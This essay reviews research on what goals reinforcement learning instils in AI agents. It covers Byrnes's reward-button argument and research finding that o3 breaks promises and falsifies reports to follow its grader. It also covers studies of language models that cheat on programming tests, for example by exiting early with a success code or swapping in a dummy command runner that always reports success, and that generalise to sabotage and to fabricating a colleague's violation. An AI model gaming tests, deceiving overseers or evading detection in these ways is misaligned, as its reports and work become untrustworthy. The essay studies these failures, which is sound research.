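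Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough. A person who has eaten one delicious meal can work out how to get back to the restaurant, and an agent that plans well could similarly work out how to get the button pressed again. But he calls the idea "a terrible plan" for any agent powerful enough to seize the button.

The result should be different if the trainer hides the button. Suppose the trainer pauses an agent after it sends an email, reads the email and gives a score before the agent resumes. The agent sees nothing between sending the email and receiving the reward, so sending a good email gets the credit. Byrnes expects that sending a good email would then simply feel satisfying to the agent. He still thinks the plan would fail, because he expects the agent to want to get a copy of itself onto the internet and gain power.

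The hidden button makes Byrnes's view compatible with Turner's. Byrnes agrees with Turner that agents don't inevitably want their reward button pressed. He claims only that a trainer can make an agent want this by following the steps above. They also have different algorithms in mind. Turner was mostly thinking of methods that don't plan with a model of the world, like the one that trained the CoinRun agent.

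### Will more learning correct an odd goal?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that the agent would end up wanting anything as simple as a button press. People addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. An agent might similarly try to remove its desire for the button, or seek the internal state that a press causes.

Byrnes replies that people want to quit because they have other desires that compete with the drug, and his conditions remove that competition. He also expects continued learning to correct strange generalisations. If the agent expects a reward from any red button, it will press a wrong one, get no reward and lower the value it assigns to that button. With a learning rate of 0.3, a value of 8 would fall to 2.7 after three unrewarded presses.

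This reply works for mistakes that the agent can make repeatedly and survive. The CoinRun agents would probably have improved if they had kept learning in the new levels, since including a small share of such levels in training helped so much. But continued learning cannot correct the agent if it always avoids an action, or if it takes one that it cannot undo. Byrnes acknowledges this and gives self-modification as an example. Learning also steers the agent towards whatever actually produces reward. If the agent built a second button and connected it to its reward channel, it would learn that the new button was just as good. Byrnes relies on computer security to prevent this.

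Byrnes worries more broadly about what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and its results. Such a reward can punish a lie only if somebody detects it. He argues that the agent will therefore learn to avoid getting caught and to value seeming to complete a task over completing it.

Suppose a trainer detects 80% of an agent's lies. A detected lie earns −1, an undetected one earns +1, and honesty earns 0. If the agent cannot predict which lies she will detect, lying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and training favours honesty. If it can predict them perfectly, it can tell only the lies she will miss and earn +1 for each. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that understands its trainer well. A reward that depended on the agent's thoughts could distinguish an honest agent from one that only avoids getting caught, but someone would have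 to know how to read those thoughts.

### Do language models follow the grader?

Language models can represent the reward process in a way that the CoinRun agent could not. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether this ability affects how the models behave. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

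A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and its leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
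3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how differently they behaved.

The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

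They then studied OpenAI's o3 at several stages of reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference (percentage points) |
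|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model followed the grader in both cases. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. In 14 tests on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices in conflicts between other parties changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the late model was just more easily influenced by documents.

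Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. When the grader's preference conflicted with someone else's over one point of style, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A version trained to cheat on programming tests shifted 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the figures were 2 and 15.

These results are good evidence that beliefs about reward can guide a trained model, but they do not show that reward is its final goal. The measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The evidence that this effect grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents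 and training extensively to get reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

### When cheating spreads

Training can also affect behaviour that never earned any reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it on the company's own programming tasks. One trick was to exit the program with a success code before the tests ran. The researchers then gave the model six tests of misalignment unrelated to the training tasks.

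Anthropic models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in other situations. According to Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the effect was strong and consistent across the evaluations and included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the models and training tasks are private.

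Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it in March 2026 with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. After training on synthetic documents, the worst model had an average misalignment rate of 12.8%, much of it from one test in which an AI trading assistant can invent a legal violation by a human colleague so that the firm will expand its use of AI. The model did this in 65% of trials but scored no more than 5.5% on three other tests. A comparison model trained with the cheats disabled also became somewhat misaligned, which makes the effect of cheating less certain.

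In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but did not rise in the same way in runs where it never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were similar to those of models that had never cheated. Anthropic had found the same, though Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. In Jose and Stastny's runs, the same kind of cheating earned the same reward with and without the prompt, yet the trained models behaved differently in other situations. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, since the prompt changed how the model represented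 the action.

Changing the model's stated beliefs beforehand did not reduce misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's account of its values can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

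Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no hints or documents, but Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b still discovered many ways to cheat. Gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" first, and in one case it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Neither model became more misaligned on Anthropic's six tests, even when the researchers told them during training that cheating was terrible. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the models learned a collection of tricks and at most a weak drive to use them. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one trick and stopped, even when they could have found the file that calculated the reward.

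This can be consistent with the large shift that Højmark and colleagues measured in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b. Finding a new way to raise its reward takes persistence, but a model that isn't determined to pursue reward may still readily follow a grader's preference for quotation marks once it believes the preference exists.

### Approval, novelty and control

An agent could learn different goals from live rewards than from prediction-based ones. For each reward, the table gives invented examples of goals that would fit it in training, and a later situation in which those goals would lead to different behavior.

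| What produces the reward | Goals that could fit | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A trainer presses a visible button | A tidy room, her approval, the press | She leans on the button by accident |
| A system detects her smiles | Her wellbeing, her smile | She smiles politely while in pain |
| Prediction error | Unfamiliar sights, opening doors | Every door leads to a familiar room |
| Empowerment | Having many options, holding keys | Somebody changes the locks |
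| Avoiding surprise | Predictability, darkness | Something noisy moves into the dark cupboard |

An agent trained only on its own predictions has no reason to seek approval unless a person happens to affect those predictions. This removes one way it could learn to deceive a supervisor. But the agent could still learn to seek control over its surroundings, including the people in them, and nothing in its reward would discourage that.

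Byrnes's mechanism suggests another difference. A button press can keep producing reward indefinitely, but a new sight produces less prediction error each time the agent sees it. A curious agent is therefore unlikely to become attached to one particular sight, and may instead come to value a kind of event that often leads to new sights, such as opening a door. Rewards for empowerment or avoiding surprise need not fade, so an agent rewarded for empowerment could become attached to a bunch of keys, and one rewarded for avoiding surprise could become attached to a dark cupboard. These are guesses that need testing.

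There is much less evidence about agents trained on prediction-based rewards. None of the experiments on CoinRun, o3 or cheating language models used one. Burda and colleagues' experiments with curiosity-driven game-playing agents show what behaviour curiosity can produce, but not whether the agents sought novelty itself or things that usually came with it.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) comes closer, with rewards based on an agent's internal needs, which work somewhat like hunger. In an earlier study by the same researchers, agents could solve a task or use an easy action that reset their needs. They learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task, even though solving it would have earned the most reward. The newer paper used a computer search to find a better reward, but adding a free reset action made agents trained with that reward do worse than agents trained on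 the task alone.

So the earlier agents pursued neither the task nor the most reward they could get. But these rewards depended on needs rather than predictions, and the reset was available during training, so the experiments do not show what goal an agent would pursue in a new situation.

A version of CoinRun for curiosity could test this. Researchers could train an agent in buildings where everything new is behind red doors, then stop its learning and put the new things behind blue doors. An agent that pursues novelty should try the blue doors after finding only familiar rooms behind the red ones, while one that has learned to pursue red doors would keep opening them.
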